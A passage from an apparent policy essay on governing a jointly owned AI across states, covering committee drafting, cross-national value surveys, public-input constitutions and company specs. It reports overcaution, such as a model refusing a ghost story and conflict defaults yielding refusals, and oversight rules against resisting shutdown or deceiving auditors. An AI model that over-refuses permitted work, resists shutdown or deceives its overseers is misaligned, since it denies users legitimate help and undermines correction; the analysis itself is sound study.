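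The clearer concepts helped the experts settle the question, but it also helped that governments had already accepted the division of responsibility when the UN Human Rights Council unanimously welcomed Ruggie's framework. Governments had reached no such agreement on sexual orientation, and there the same experts, using the same procedure, produced a vaguer phrase.

Critics claim that technical framing only hides disputes over values, and more of the evidence supports this view. In the ractopamine case, both sides talked about science while disagreeing about what farming should be like. In JTC 21, the choice between a developer's convenience and a stranger's privacy can turn into a discussion of acceptable risk, which few outsiders will follow. But the claim is too broad if it means that technical work achieves nothing, because disputes over values usually come mixed with problems that better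 drafting can solve. A committee is good at separating the two, but this helps only if it then treats them differently.

### The privacy rule goes through comment resolution

Suppose the owners give a committee this draft: "The model must not help anyone identify a person in a photograph without that person's consent." The committee receives five comments and records them in a table, much as an ISO committee would.

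| From | Comment | Proposed change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | An officer could avoid the rule by asking for the person's social media account instead of a name | Cover online accounts | Accepted |
| State B | The rule conflicts with national law, which lets police identify people at marches without a permit | Add "except where national law permits" | Accepted with changes |
| State C | A hospital could not use the model to identify an unconscious patient | Add an exception for emergencies | Accepted |
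| A press association, without a vote | A reader could not ask which minister appears in a news photograph | Exclude public figures | Accepted |
| An engineer from B | A wrong match could lead police to an innocent person | Forbid uncertain matches | Accepted |

The revised rule reads: "The model must not help anyone find out who a person in a photograph is, or find that person's online accounts, without their consent. Exceptions are public figures in their public role, medical emergencies, and requests made under appropriate legal authority. The model must not offer uncertain matches."

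Four of the changes improve the rule, and nobody had to give up a value to accept them. The drafting on patients and ministers had been careless, and A had found a gap. If the committee had received only these comments, it would be fair to say that technical work had settled the matter.

In the change for B, the editor replaced "national law" with "appropriate legal authority" to satisfy both B and A, but A's expert takes the new phrase to mean a judge's order, while B's expert takes it to mean the police statute. When the officer uploads the photograph of the crowd and cites that statute, a model trained on B's reading will look for the woman with the red banner. The engineer's change will make that search more reliable, which protects bystanders from mistaken arrest but does not protect her. The committee's record would still show all five comments as resolved.

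A could vote against the revised rule, and with only three members, one vote against is enough to block it under ISO's thresholds. But A's expert may not notice the problem, because the phrase sounds like a safeguard. As with the vague verb in the rule on religion, asking both experts to apply the rule to this photograph before they approve the wording would reveal the disagreement.

The committee should then leave the competing phrases in square brackets, as treaty drafters often do: "requests for which [a court has ordered the identification] [national law permits the identification]". The experts could finish the rest of the rule without deciding between the two phrases. Their governments would receive a text that covered patients, ministers and false matches, and would have to make the one remaining choice under their own names.

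## Surveys and public-input trials across countries

The governments could ask the people they govern before choosing between a court order and a police statute. Researchers use the term value elicitation for asking people what an AI should do or value, through a survey, a rating task or a group discussion. They have done this in many countries since 2018, and three projects have also connected the public's answers to the rules used to train a model.

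### From car crashes to conversations

The Moral Machine was a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not avoid a crash. Edmond Awad and colleagues collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories for *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). Visitors mostly preferred to spare people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. When the researchers grouped 130 countries by the strength of these preferences, they found three clusters. The Western cluster covered North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one was mostly Latin American. The preference for saving the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one.

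The clusters describe averages among people who chose to visit the site, many of them young, university-educated men. Visitors also had to decide who should die in situations almost nobody will ever face. Later studies asked the more ordinary question of which answers people want from a chatbot.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked each to hold six conversations with AI models: two about anything, two about their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset covers 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

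Participants ranked the models differently depending on where they came from. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and llama-7b ranked seven places lower in Asia. But individuals' preferences also differed when they asked almost the same question, such as whether God exists. In the American sample, even the most popular model had a 45% chance of being someone's favourite out of four. Participants broadly agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful. They were much more divided on whether it should align with their values, and on average rated the importance of this at 54 out of 100.

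All the participants spoke English and did paid online tasks, and the sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated. At least 600 of the 1,500 places went to Britain and the United States, leaving at most 900 for studies in 33 other countries, an average of about 27 people each.

Meta paid for much larger national samples. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose their favourite of four answers to everyday requests. The researchers had selected these from AI-generated answers to contrast traditional with secular values, or personal autonomy with economic and physical security. In all five countries, most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but a substantial number leaned clearly towards each combination of values.

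The researchers also showed that people's choices depend heavily on the options they get. If a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss," some people would like the model to offer comfort based on their faith, while others want secular advice. If the model gives four answers and all are secular, a believer can only pick the least bad one, and the data will not show what they wanted. When the researchers generated four answers in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. When they asked a model for four answers with diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. They used the more varied answers to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by a separate group of 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries.

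In a joint project, whoever generates the sample answers would have the same influence. If graders from B never see an answer that B's public would like, their ratings will make B look more content with A's preferences than it is.

Global Dialogues reaches more countries with fewer people in each. In one round, the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that develops ways for the public to influence AI, surveyed 1,000 people from around 70 countries. According to the group's *Global Dialogues Challenge*, anyone may use the data. A round can show which concerns are common around the world, but it includes too few people from each country to show much about any single one.

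| Study | People | Countries | Average per country | Margin of error for one country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, outside Britain and the US | Up to 900 | 33 | 27 | ±19 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, national surveys | 15,000 | 5 | 3,000 | ±2 points |
| Collective Intelligence Project, one round | 1,000 | About 70 | 14 | ±26 points |

The margins apply to a question that divides a country evenly, and they assume a random sample, which none of these studies had. If seven out of fourteen people in B would let the model write the landlord sketch, the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters, a range too wide to justify a government changing its vote.

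### What people say about speech, religion and privacy

Opinion surveys on free speech are closer to the disputes between A, B and C. *Who in The World Supports Free Speech?* (Skaaning and Krishnarajan, 2025) reports on 33 countries that the polling company YouGov and its partners surveyed in October 2024. The Future of Free Speech (2025), the think tank that designed the survey, combined eight questions into an index. Support ranged from 54% to 88%, a majority in every country. It was highest in Norway, Denmark and Hungary, and lowest in Jordan, Malaysia and Nigeria.

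In most of the countries, support for free speech fell when people were asked about statements that insult the flag, offend minorities or their own religion, or support homosexual relationships. The Business Standard's *People want free speech—for themselves* gives figures from an earlier round, published in 2021. When asked whether the government should be able to restrict statements that offend their own religion or beliefs, 75% of respondents in Pakistan said yes, as did 73% in Turkey, 47% in Germany, and 37% in both Britain and France.

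People were stricter still about AI. In every country surveyed, including Norway, fewer than half supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the flag, according to *People want AI regulation — but they don't trust the regulators*, published by the American free speech group FIRE. If the owners settled the landlord sketch by public vote, the model might therefore refuse to write it even in A, whose law protects religious satire. But an abstract question about offensive content may bring to mind something much nastier than a founder losing an argument about rent, so the owners would learn more by showing people the sketch.

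Opinions also change quickly enough to matter for a model that will be in use for years. Between the two surveys, people in Sweden, Poland, France, Japan and Israel became more willing to let the government prevent criticism of their own religion. Overall support for free speech rose in Indonesia, Malaysia and Pakistan, though all three still ranked near the bottom. A government that justified its vote with a survey would have to repeat the survey from time to time.

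On privacy, Genia Kostka, Léa Steinacker and Miriam Meckel compared attitudes to facial recognition in *Between Security and Convenience* (2021). Acceptance was highest in China and lowest in Germany, with Britain and the US in between. This is some evidence of how publics might view the police officer's request, but people who accept facial recognition at an airport may not accept it at a protest. Respondents in China also had more reason than those elsewhere to be careful about how they answered.

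### How much of the disagreement lies between countries

A government has one position on each rule, so its vote can represent differences between countries but not differences among its own citizens. On the 2021 question about religious offence, about 89% of the variation in people's answers lies within countries and only 11% between them, if the five countries count equally. This is true even with the large gap between Pakistan's 75% and Britain's 37%.

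On average, 53.8% of respondents said yes. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is the share who say yes times the share who do not, here 0.538 × 0.462, or about 0.249. The variance of the five national percentages around their average is about 0.029, which is 11% of the total variance. The Business Standard chose these countries partly to show a contrast, so this percentage would probably be even smaller for a set with more countries in the middle.

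If the five governments followed their majorities, Pakistan and Turkey would still vote for restrictions and the other three against. Voting by country thus turns a moderate difference in opinion into opposite votes. It also leaves out the roughly 35% of respondents who disagreed with their own country's majority, if everyone who did not say yes counts as opposed.

Other evidence suggests that disagreement within countries is large. The Future of Free Speech found significant differences between social groups within countries. Women, for example, were less willing than men to allow statements that offend minorities or religion, but more willing to allow statements that approve of homosexual relationships. Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz analysed several large international surveys in *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?* (2011) and found that countries agreed more than they disagreed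 about which values matter most, with conformity the main exception.

The pattern does not hold for every dispute. In *The Global Divide on Homosexuality Persists* (2020), the Pew Research Center found that 94% of people in Sweden but only 7% in Nigeria thought society should accept homosexuality. In a sample of just these two countries, the same calculation would put about three quarters of the variation between them. They were the extremes among 34 countries, but the contrast shows that the split depends on the question as well as on which countries answer it. A national version would override a large minority on religious satire almost everywhere, whereas on the sixteen-year-old's question it could fail him even if it matched what nearly everyone in his country thinks.

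### Who gets asked, and whether they answer freely

Most of these studies recruited participants online. A polling company can match its sample to the census by age, sex and region, but the sample still leaves out people who are never online, and a villager without a smartphone may hold different views from a city-dweller of the same age. Some studies also deliberately excluded people. The organisers of an American trial of public input required participants to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because earlier pilots had produced too much nonsense.

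Translation can change a question's meaning. A word for "offensive" may suggest bad manners in one language and a grave insult in another, so people in two countries could answer differently even if they agreed. Meta hired professional translators, while PRISM avoided the problem by admitting only English speakers, who may be unusually open to foreign ideas. Kirk and colleagues also warn that scores on their slider are hard to compare between people, because one person's 70 may express as much enthusiasm as another's 90.

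Fear is harder to correct for. In a country that punishes blasphemy, someone who would happily watch the landlord sketch may not admit it to an interviewer. The Future of Free Speech's *Who Cares About Free Speech?* (2021) reports that people in many countries understated their tolerance of criticism of their own religion and tended to exaggerate how much they valued the right to criticise their government. An ordinary survey might therefore overstate public support for B's ban on satire.

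Researchers can reduce the fear with a list experiment. They show half the respondents four harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half get the same four plus "Comedians should be free to joke about our religion's founder." If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 40% agree with the sensitive one, and nobody has had to say so. The method needs large samples, and it gives the share for a group rather than anyone's individual view, which also makes it safer to use in B.

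### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project were probably the first to train a language model on rules that members of the public had written together. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the 2023 trial. The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the national population by age, gender, income and region. On a website called Polis, participants voted on proposed rules for a chatbot and could then add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 proposals, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

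The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" on the technical grounds that the model, a chatbot in 2023, could not do this. For states that jointly own an AI and control police forces, whether it should report illegal activity would be one of the most important questions on the list.

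Next, Polis sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied together the share of each group that agreed, a measure called group-aware consensus. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The researchers based the cut-off on the length of Anthropic's existing constitution rather than on anything the participants had said. They counted 95 separate ideas in that document and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. The lowest accepted score was 0.723.

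The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between two answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final text had 75 principles, and about half its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. One statement said the AI should put the common good before individual rights, and another said it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. The researchers left out both because the two groups disagreed about them.

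Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models performed almost equally in mathematics and general knowledge, and people who talked to both found them about equally helpful and harmless. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories. But its answers to political survey questions were slightly less like those of Americans in every group from very conservative to very liberal. The public had asked for impartiality, and the researchers think its model matched people's opinions less closely because it declined political questions more often.

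When people approve a rule without seeing it applied, it can have effects they didn't intend. The public constitution, for example, included a rule that the model should prefer whichever answer was "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution refused, while the one trained on Anthropic's constitution began a story about a girl alone in a house at night. Participants had probably been thinking of a menacing chatbot rather than a ghost story.

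The trial had no way to set priorities among the principles. The model had to be as law-abiding as possible and also go along with conversations "without filter", and the researchers left the model to deal with such conflicts. When either the public or governments approve rules one clause at a time, the approved clauses can contradict each other.

### What support in every group selects

A joint project would probably treat each member state as a group. Suppose it surveys equal numbers of people in states A, B and C about three statements, with the invented results below. The last column multiplies the three national shares, as Huang and colleagues did with their two groups.

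| The model should... | State A | State B | State C | Overall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| write comic sketches about religious founders | 95% | 30% | 85% | 70% | 0.24 |
| give a reason when it refuses a joke about religion | 85% | 70% | 79% | 78% | 0.47 |
| treat religious believers with respect | 88% | 96% | 92% | 92% | 0.78 |

The statement about sketches has 70% support overall, enough for a two-thirds majority, but it loses badly in B. If the owners count people rather than states, the result depends on each state's population. If eight out of ten people in the project lived in B and the rest were split equally between A and C, overall support would fall to 42%.

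Requiring a majority in every state would remove the statement about the sketch but keep the other two. With the American cut-off of 0.723, only the statement about respect for believers would pass, partly because people in A and B can interpret it differently. The cut-off would exclude the statement about giving a reason, although at least 70% of people in every state agree with it. That statement would have helped the student because it gives the model a definite instruction.

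A cut-off based on the product also becomes harder to reach as the number of groups grows. To reach 0.723 with equal support everywhere, a statement needs about 85% in each of two groups, 90% in each of three, and 97% in each of ten. A project with ten member states that copied the American cut-off would select little beyond rules about being courteous and avoiding obvious harm. The owners would have to lower the cut-off, and whoever chose the new number would decide which disputed rules were included.

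*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the American process as "a kind of rule by the majority". This is fair for minorities that don't form a group of their own, because the formula gives equal power to each group, whatever its size. In the American trial, Polis found only two groups among a thousand people, so a religious minority of 3% would have been absorbed into one or the other. If the groups were whole countries, gay teenagers in B would count only as a tiny part of B.

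The owners could learn more from the same votes by using them to sort statements rather than to pass or reject them. Statements that pass everywhere could go into the shared core. Those that clearly fail in one state but have strong support elsewhere would be candidates for a national version, provided that opting out harmed nobody outside that state and did not defeat the rule's purpose. Statements that divide people within every country would need a default that individual users can change, because separate national versions would help few people.

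### OpenAI's global exercise

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to compare an existing specification with what people wanted. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the US. All of them could read English, though they could explain their views in their own language. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 specific requests and gave reasons. Because they judged actual answers rather than abstract rules, they could see what they were choosing.

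OpenAI had another AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lowest on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Some of the 80% agreement may come from the ranking model's training rather than from the Model Spec, since OpenAI notes that the model had already learned from data about human preferences. The figure is also an average over requests that OpenAI selected, and a different set could raise or lower it. Member states would probably argue about which model should do the ranking, since a model built in A might interpret the same sentence more permissively than one built in B.

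OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted amendments and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to people's choices. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and an AI model checked whether participants' reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But reading every response would be impractical with many more participants.

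The company's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes affected the guidelines on political content. Reviewers also considered dangers that would not be visible in a single conversation, such as mass political persuasion. OpenAI was less willing to change rules that ranked high in its chain of command, and it did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. When it published the exercise, the amendments had not yet appeared in the Model Spec, so nobody had measured their effect on a model.

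A company may reasonably reserve the final decision for itself, but governments that did so would be judging their own citizens' complaints about rules they themselves had negotiated. OpenAI published the participants' responses, so outsiders can look for disagreements that its reviewers left out. A joint project should at least publish the responses and the reason for every rejection.

### The Swiss AI Charter

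*Apertus* (2025) describes an openly available language model from the Swiss AI Initiative, a publicly supported national project led by Switzerland's two federal technical universities. For controversial subjects, the developers wrote a charter of eleven articles based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus and respect for cultural diversity. The articles cover topics including preventing harm, supporting collective decisions and keeping humans in control.

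The developers wrote the charter before consulting the public. They then asked 163 Swiss residents, about 88% of whom passed a basic attention check, how far AI chatbots should follow each article. Excluding neutral answers, agreement averaged 97.3% and was lowest, at 92.6%, for the article on not giving licensed professional advice. The developers kept all eleven articles. They plan to let other institutions and communities help refine the charter, but the public has not yet shaped its text.

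Such high agreement is to be expected, because few people would oppose useful answers or sound reasoning. The survey gave no examples of how the articles would apply, and respondents had to judge each article as a whole, although some contained nine clauses. In a separate question, respondents ranked the article on resolving conflicts between values among the least important, which is a problem for a document meant for controversial subjects.

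To train Apertus, the developers gave the charter to Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and had it score possible answers from 1 to 9 and then compare the best five directly. They trained Apertus to favour the answers that ranked highest. The developers instructed Qwen to score answers without thinking or explaining, so nobody can see how it applied Swiss neutrality to a particular question. They checked its scores by making good answers progressively worse. This shows that Qwen could recognise a bad answer, but not that it would choose as a Swiss citizen would between two good answers that favour different values.

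The developers also put a summary of the charter into the standing instructions they recommend for chatbots built on Apertus. Their published results on knowledge, reasoning, coding and cultural facts do not isolate the charter's effect. The trial shows that a small country can write its own rules and use them in training at modest cost, but it provides little evidence that the 163 residents, or the constitution that inspired the charter, determine what Apertus does when two values conflict.

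### Public input as a check on governments

The strongest reason for a joint project to consult the public is that governments do not always want what their citizens want. The Future of Free Speech found that people in India, Hungary and Venezuela had less freedom of speech than their survey answers suggested they wanted. Hungary and Venezuela ranked among the top five countries for public support for free speech. If such a government voted on the AI's specification, it might oppose protections that most of its citizens favour.

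Surveys would let the other owners check such a government's claims. Suppose B's minister says that nobody in B would accept a model that writes the landlord sketch, and a survey finds that 30% would. B would not have to give way, but the other owners would know that most people in B, but not all, objected. They could also ask people in B whether a scholar should be able to read such a sketch in private. If most said yes while B's negotiators said no, the government would have to explain why it was stricter than its public.

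Consultation also matters when governments fail to agree. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* warns that, without alternatives, "private defaults become global rules." If A and B deadlock, evidence about what people in both states would accept gives them a better starting point than the specification of the company that built the model.

This would work only if B's government did not control the survey. An independent organisation would have to draw the sample, using questions the owners had agreed on beforehand, and publish the results before the vote. B could refuse to let researchers in, or frighten people into giving the official answer. The owners could make access for independent surveys a condition of membership, but they could not make people in B feel safe answering honestly.

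### When the public wants less freedom

The main objection is that majorities often support restricting other people's rights. About three quarters of respondents in Pakistan and Turkey would let the government restrict speech that offends their religion. Between 2021 and 2024, people in India, Lebanon, South Africa, Mexico and the United States became more willing to let the government suppress statements in favour of homosexual relationships. A rule based on these answers would make the model less useful to religious dissenters and to the sixteen-year-old, and public support would give the rule authority.

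Kirk and colleagues simulated what would happen if 100 Americans chose one model for the whole country. When all 100 were white, the average American seemed slightly better off than when the 100 were representative of the population, but people who were not white were worse off. If the owners of a joint model looked only at average satisfaction, they might call that an improvement and miss the harm.

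FIRE's article argues that democracies "are not mere megaphones for majorities" and must protect the freedoms that make self-government possible. A German government commission put this into practice when it said that self-driving cars must not choose victims by age. A year later, the Moral Machine's results showed a widespread preference for saving the young, but that preference gave the commission no reason to think that an older person's life deserved less protection.

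The objection is convincing for rules that protect people from their government or from a hostile majority. For example, a survey should not be able to remove the rule against helping to identify a peaceful protester. The objection is much weaker for tone, crude language, or how much a model should volunteer about a disputed subject, where following the majority does the minority little harm, especially if users can change the default. OpenAI is reluctant to change its highest-ranking rules in response to public input, which roughly matches this division.

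If governments decide which rules are exempt from public challenge, they could use the exemption to avoid scrutiny. B could classify its ban on satire as a protection for believers and refuse to consult anyone about it. To prevent this, the owners could limit the exemption to rules that tell the model not to harm or expose a person. The public could then challenge B's ban and other rules about what users may read or write, but not the rules that protect the protester's anonymity and what the boy said in confidence.

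The boy's opinion would still be missing, because PRISM and the American trial admitted only adults. The owners could survey teenagers separately, with precautions such as a list experiment, but in B those whose answers mattered most would have the best reasons to refuse.

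## Rules already in use at AI companies and in national versions

AI companies have already decided, without a vote in any parliament, what their models should tell a teenager who is thinking of coming out. Their published rules settle some of the four disputes in the text and leave others to the model's judgement, to paying customers or to national law. The main documents are OpenAI's Model Spec, the constitution Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026, and a draft code Microsoft released in September 2026.

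### What the companies' rules would do with the four requests

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic protects heads of state from ridicule, so both would normally let a model write the rude poem about the president. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI aims to give users as much freedom as is "safe and feasible". Anthropic compares Claude to "a judge, a mediator, or a civil servant" who serves people on every side of a political divide. A model that acts this way should be as willing to mock one president as another.

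Both companies would also normally allow the landlord sketch, which is State A's position, but their customers can change this. OpenAI gives the businesses that build on its models "broad latitude" to restrict them, trusting that a business with overly strict rules will lose users to its competitors. That reasoning fails in State B, where the law would stop the competitors from offering the sketch too.

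The police officer's request may fall under OpenAI's ban on any use of its models for "persecution or mass surveillance" or for "eroding participation in civic processes". The officer could reply that one photograph is not mass surveillance and that enforcing a permit law is not persecution. Anthropic has Claude weigh "freedom from undue surveillance" against other considerations, but "undue" is about as vague as "arbitrary" in the Covenant. Another passage in Claude's constitution may help the woman with the red banner more. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. But identifying a marcher is much less serious than shooting at her, and the model would have to judge whether the police are acting illegitimately.

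Since December 2025, OpenAI has had separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, which cover the sixteen-year-old. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) say the model should respect teenagers, refuse to join in "any efforts to conceal harm", and encourage them to involve parents "and other trusted adults or professionals" when there is a credible risk. This is sensible for most dangers, but this boy's parents may be the danger. The words about other adults matter most for him because they let the model suggest a teacher or a helpline. How the model applies the phrase about concealing harm depends on what counts as harm. A would say that the boy is keeping a private matter to himself, while B might say that he is hiding something harmful from his family.

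Anthropic requires users of its own app to be at least 18, but other businesses can build products for younger users on Claude. Whatever such a business instructs, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look elsewhere, and should give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. A joint project could use these two duties as the minimum that no national version may remove.

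Microsoft's draft code, which is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), is mainly about human control. According to Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, the code ranks itself first, the policies of operators (the organisations that deploy the model) second, and users' preferences third. A model must fail at its task rather than seriously violate the code, must never resist shutdown, and must not hide information from human auditors. Microsoft does not yet train its models on the draft, but plans to use a revised version to guide them from 2027.

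The rule on auditors guards against an AI that deceives the people overseeing it. A joint project that copied the rule would have to define who counts as an auditor. If one member state's police could audit a chatbot for teenagers, the rule would give them whatever a teenager had told the chatbot in confidence.

### A place for national rules in the chain of command

Until September 2025, OpenAI gave the rules that nobody could override the same authority as the instructions it varied from product to product. It now ranks the fixed rules, which it calls "root", above the variable instructions, which it calls "system". This change suggests where a member state could fit into OpenAI's chain of command. The last column below shows how a joint project might use each level.

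| Level | What it contains at OpenAI | Possible use in a joint project |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Rules that no message can override | The shared core |
| System | Rules that only OpenAI can set, and that may vary with the product or the user's age | National versions |
| Developer | Instructions from businesses that build on the model | Instructions from agencies and firms in a member state |
| User | Users' requests, and defaults that change only on an explicit instruction | The same |
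| Guideline | Defaults that can change with the context | Tone and crude language |

B's national rules would then take precedence over instructions from B's telephone companies, and the shared core would take precedence over B's national rules. The owners would still have to decide who writes the rules at the system level. If B wrote its own, the other owners would need a way to check them against the core. If the project's staff wrote them, B would depend on the staff to describe its law correctly.

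When two of OpenAI's top-level, or root, principles conflict, "the model should default to inaction". This is a cautious choice for a company whose root rules are mostly prohibitions. In a joint project, clause-by-clause voting could easily put both a right to satire and a duty to respect the sacred into the core, and this default would then decide the dispute. The model would not write the sketch or advise the boy, so B would win in those cases, and it would not identify the marcher, so A would win in that one. A state that mainly wanted refusals could get them by adding a principle that conflicted with another state's.

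OpenAI lists four updates to the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, so member states that insisted on approving every amendment would have had to negotiate four times in eleven months. The first update included changes based on what participants said in the company's public-input exercise. The latest clarified how models should handle false premises and relationships with teenagers.

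### Explained judgement and missing human rights

Anthropic gives Claude a short list of things it must never do, such as helping to build a biological weapon. For most other questions, it explains what to consider and why. The company accepts that fixed rules are more predictable, easier to check and harder for a manipulative user to argue away. But the people writing rules can't foresee every case, and a model that follows the rules rigidly may do harm in the cases they missed.

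Anthropic's other reason is that it worries about what a model may learn from a bare rule. A model trained always to recommend professional help when a user raises an emotional subject, even when this does the user no good, may learn the broader lesson that it should protect itself rather than care about the person. The company hopes that reasons will generalise better.

This hope creates a problem for a joint project whose members accept the same rule for different reasons, as A, B and C might with a ban on inciting violence against believers. Once developers also train the model on explanations, somebody has to choose between A's aim of protecting individuals and B's aim of honouring the faithful. The choice matters because the model will apply the reason to cases that the rule does not cover. If it is trained on B's reason, it may refuse the landlord sketch, even though the sketch incites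 nobody.

Rules that rely on the model's judgement are also harder for governments to check before a vote. A government can read a list and object to one item, but if the text tells the model to weigh privacy against legitimate authority, the government will have little idea what the model would do with the photograph of the march. Worked examples would help, as they do in OpenAI's document.

*In Claude We Trust?*, by the legal scholar Yuval Shany, criticises Anthropic's constitution for never using the term "human rights" in its 84 pages. The 2023 version drew openly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, with principles such as preferring the answer that most encourages "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Shany accepts that many of the new standards, including privacy and equal treatment, overlap with human rights, but finds that other rights, including freedom of religion,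 are not clearly integrated.

Shany's example of religion is a little too strong, since Anthropic does include "political, religious, and epistemic freedom" among the values that Claude should weigh. But Anthropic does not define the phrase or specify whether religious freedom includes leaving a religion. If it had named the right in the Covenant, it would have brought in decades of interpretation, including the Human Rights Committee's view that people may change their religion. This would help member states considerably, because they could argue about a text many of them had ratified rather than about what a company meant. It would help less with satire, where the treaties leave room for dispute.

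Another criticism is that Claude's values are Western, and Anthropic's changes to the constitution provide some evidence for it. The 2023 version included principles for choosing answers that a non-Western audience would be less likely to find harmful or offensive. The new constitution has a more general commitment to pluralism, with a warning against "flattening the world's diversity", and includes communities and traditions among the things that matter. But tradition is one consideration among many, and no rule treats mocking the founder as wrong whatever the consequences, as B's officials do.

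The two criticisms call for different remedies. Restoring the Universal Declaration would satisfy Shany, but someone who shares the American Anthropological Association's doubts of 1947 might see it as adding more Western values. I suspect most governments would still prefer to restore it, since their predecessors at least had a chance to argue about its wording.

### OpenAI's localization policy

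On 6 February 2026, OpenAI published its rules for adapting a model to one country in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*. The company says governments want "sovereign AI they can build with us", not merely a translated product. Its first named pilot is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses local curricula and teaching methods.

OpenAI's red lines apply in every country, including under agreements with governments. No version may help with weapons of mass destruction, persecution or mass surveillance, and OpenAI commits to protecting people's privacy in their conversations with AI. Within those limits, localization may change language and tone. In consumer products such as ChatGPT, it "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires the model to leave something out, the model must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information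 is missing and why, without revealing that information. It must also label anything added.

Suppose a student in B asks for a history of the founder's religion, including what sceptical historians think. The model could answer in B's language, use the respectful titles readers there expect, and begin with the believers' own account. It could not omit the historians' views to please the education ministry. If B's law banned the historians' criticism, the model would leave it out and say that it had removed criticism of a religion for legal reasons, so the student would at least know that something was missing.

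Telling users when something has been omitted is much better than silent censorship. It also improves on the vague wording diplomats tend to choose, because outsiders can test it. A researcher could ask the same questions in states A and B, compare the answers, and check whether every omission came with a notice. But OpenAI does not explain what it would do if B's law also banned the notice.

### The exception for legal compliance

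Removing a fact changes the balance of what remains, so the promise of balance holds only until a law requires an omission. Under the Model Spec, localization should never override anything above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February policy makes the matching promise without this exception and mentions legally required omissions only under transparency.

This is a large exception, because governments write the laws. OpenAI could refuse if B's ministry merely asked it to stop the model from discussing homosexuality with teenagers, but the exception would apply if B's parliament made this a law. The red lines would still rule out some laws. For example, requiring the model to report gay users to the police would amount to persecution and break the commitment on privacy. The policy therefore seems to let B stop the model from discussing homosexuality with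 the boy, but not use the model to persecute him.

OpenAI's exception requires only a law, whereas the Covenant also requires that the restriction serve a listed aim and be necessary for it. A company is badly placed to add those two conditions, because it would be judging the laws of a country where it wants to do business. The owners of a joint model could add them more easily. They could require B to explain to a review panel what aim each omission serves and why it is necessary, and the panel might allow B a wider margin of appreciation on satire than on safety advice.

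The promises about balance and disclosure also cover only the products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. It encourages developers and the administrators of organisations' subscriptions to follow them, "though we do not require it". Estonia's version belongs to ChatGPT Edu, which schools and universities buy, so it appears to count as an organisation's subscription. OpenAI responds that anyone can use the consumer product instead. A student with a phone can do that, but it doesn't help a civil servant whose ministry blocks every chatbot except its own.

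### A version for the government of the UAE

The same day, the news site Semafor reported on a test of these limits in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026). OpenAI was working on a version for the Emirati government's own use with G42, an AI company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, who is the president's brother. The version would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

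Such a line would break the promise about the balance of facts in ordinary ChatGPT, but that promise is only a recommendation in a version for a government's staff. OpenAI could therefore build what Albergotti describes without contradicting its policy. Suppose an official asks for the arguments for and against an elected parliament. The global model would give both sides, but a version with the monarchy's outlook might give mostly the arguments against, and the official might pass them on to a minister as neutral analysis.

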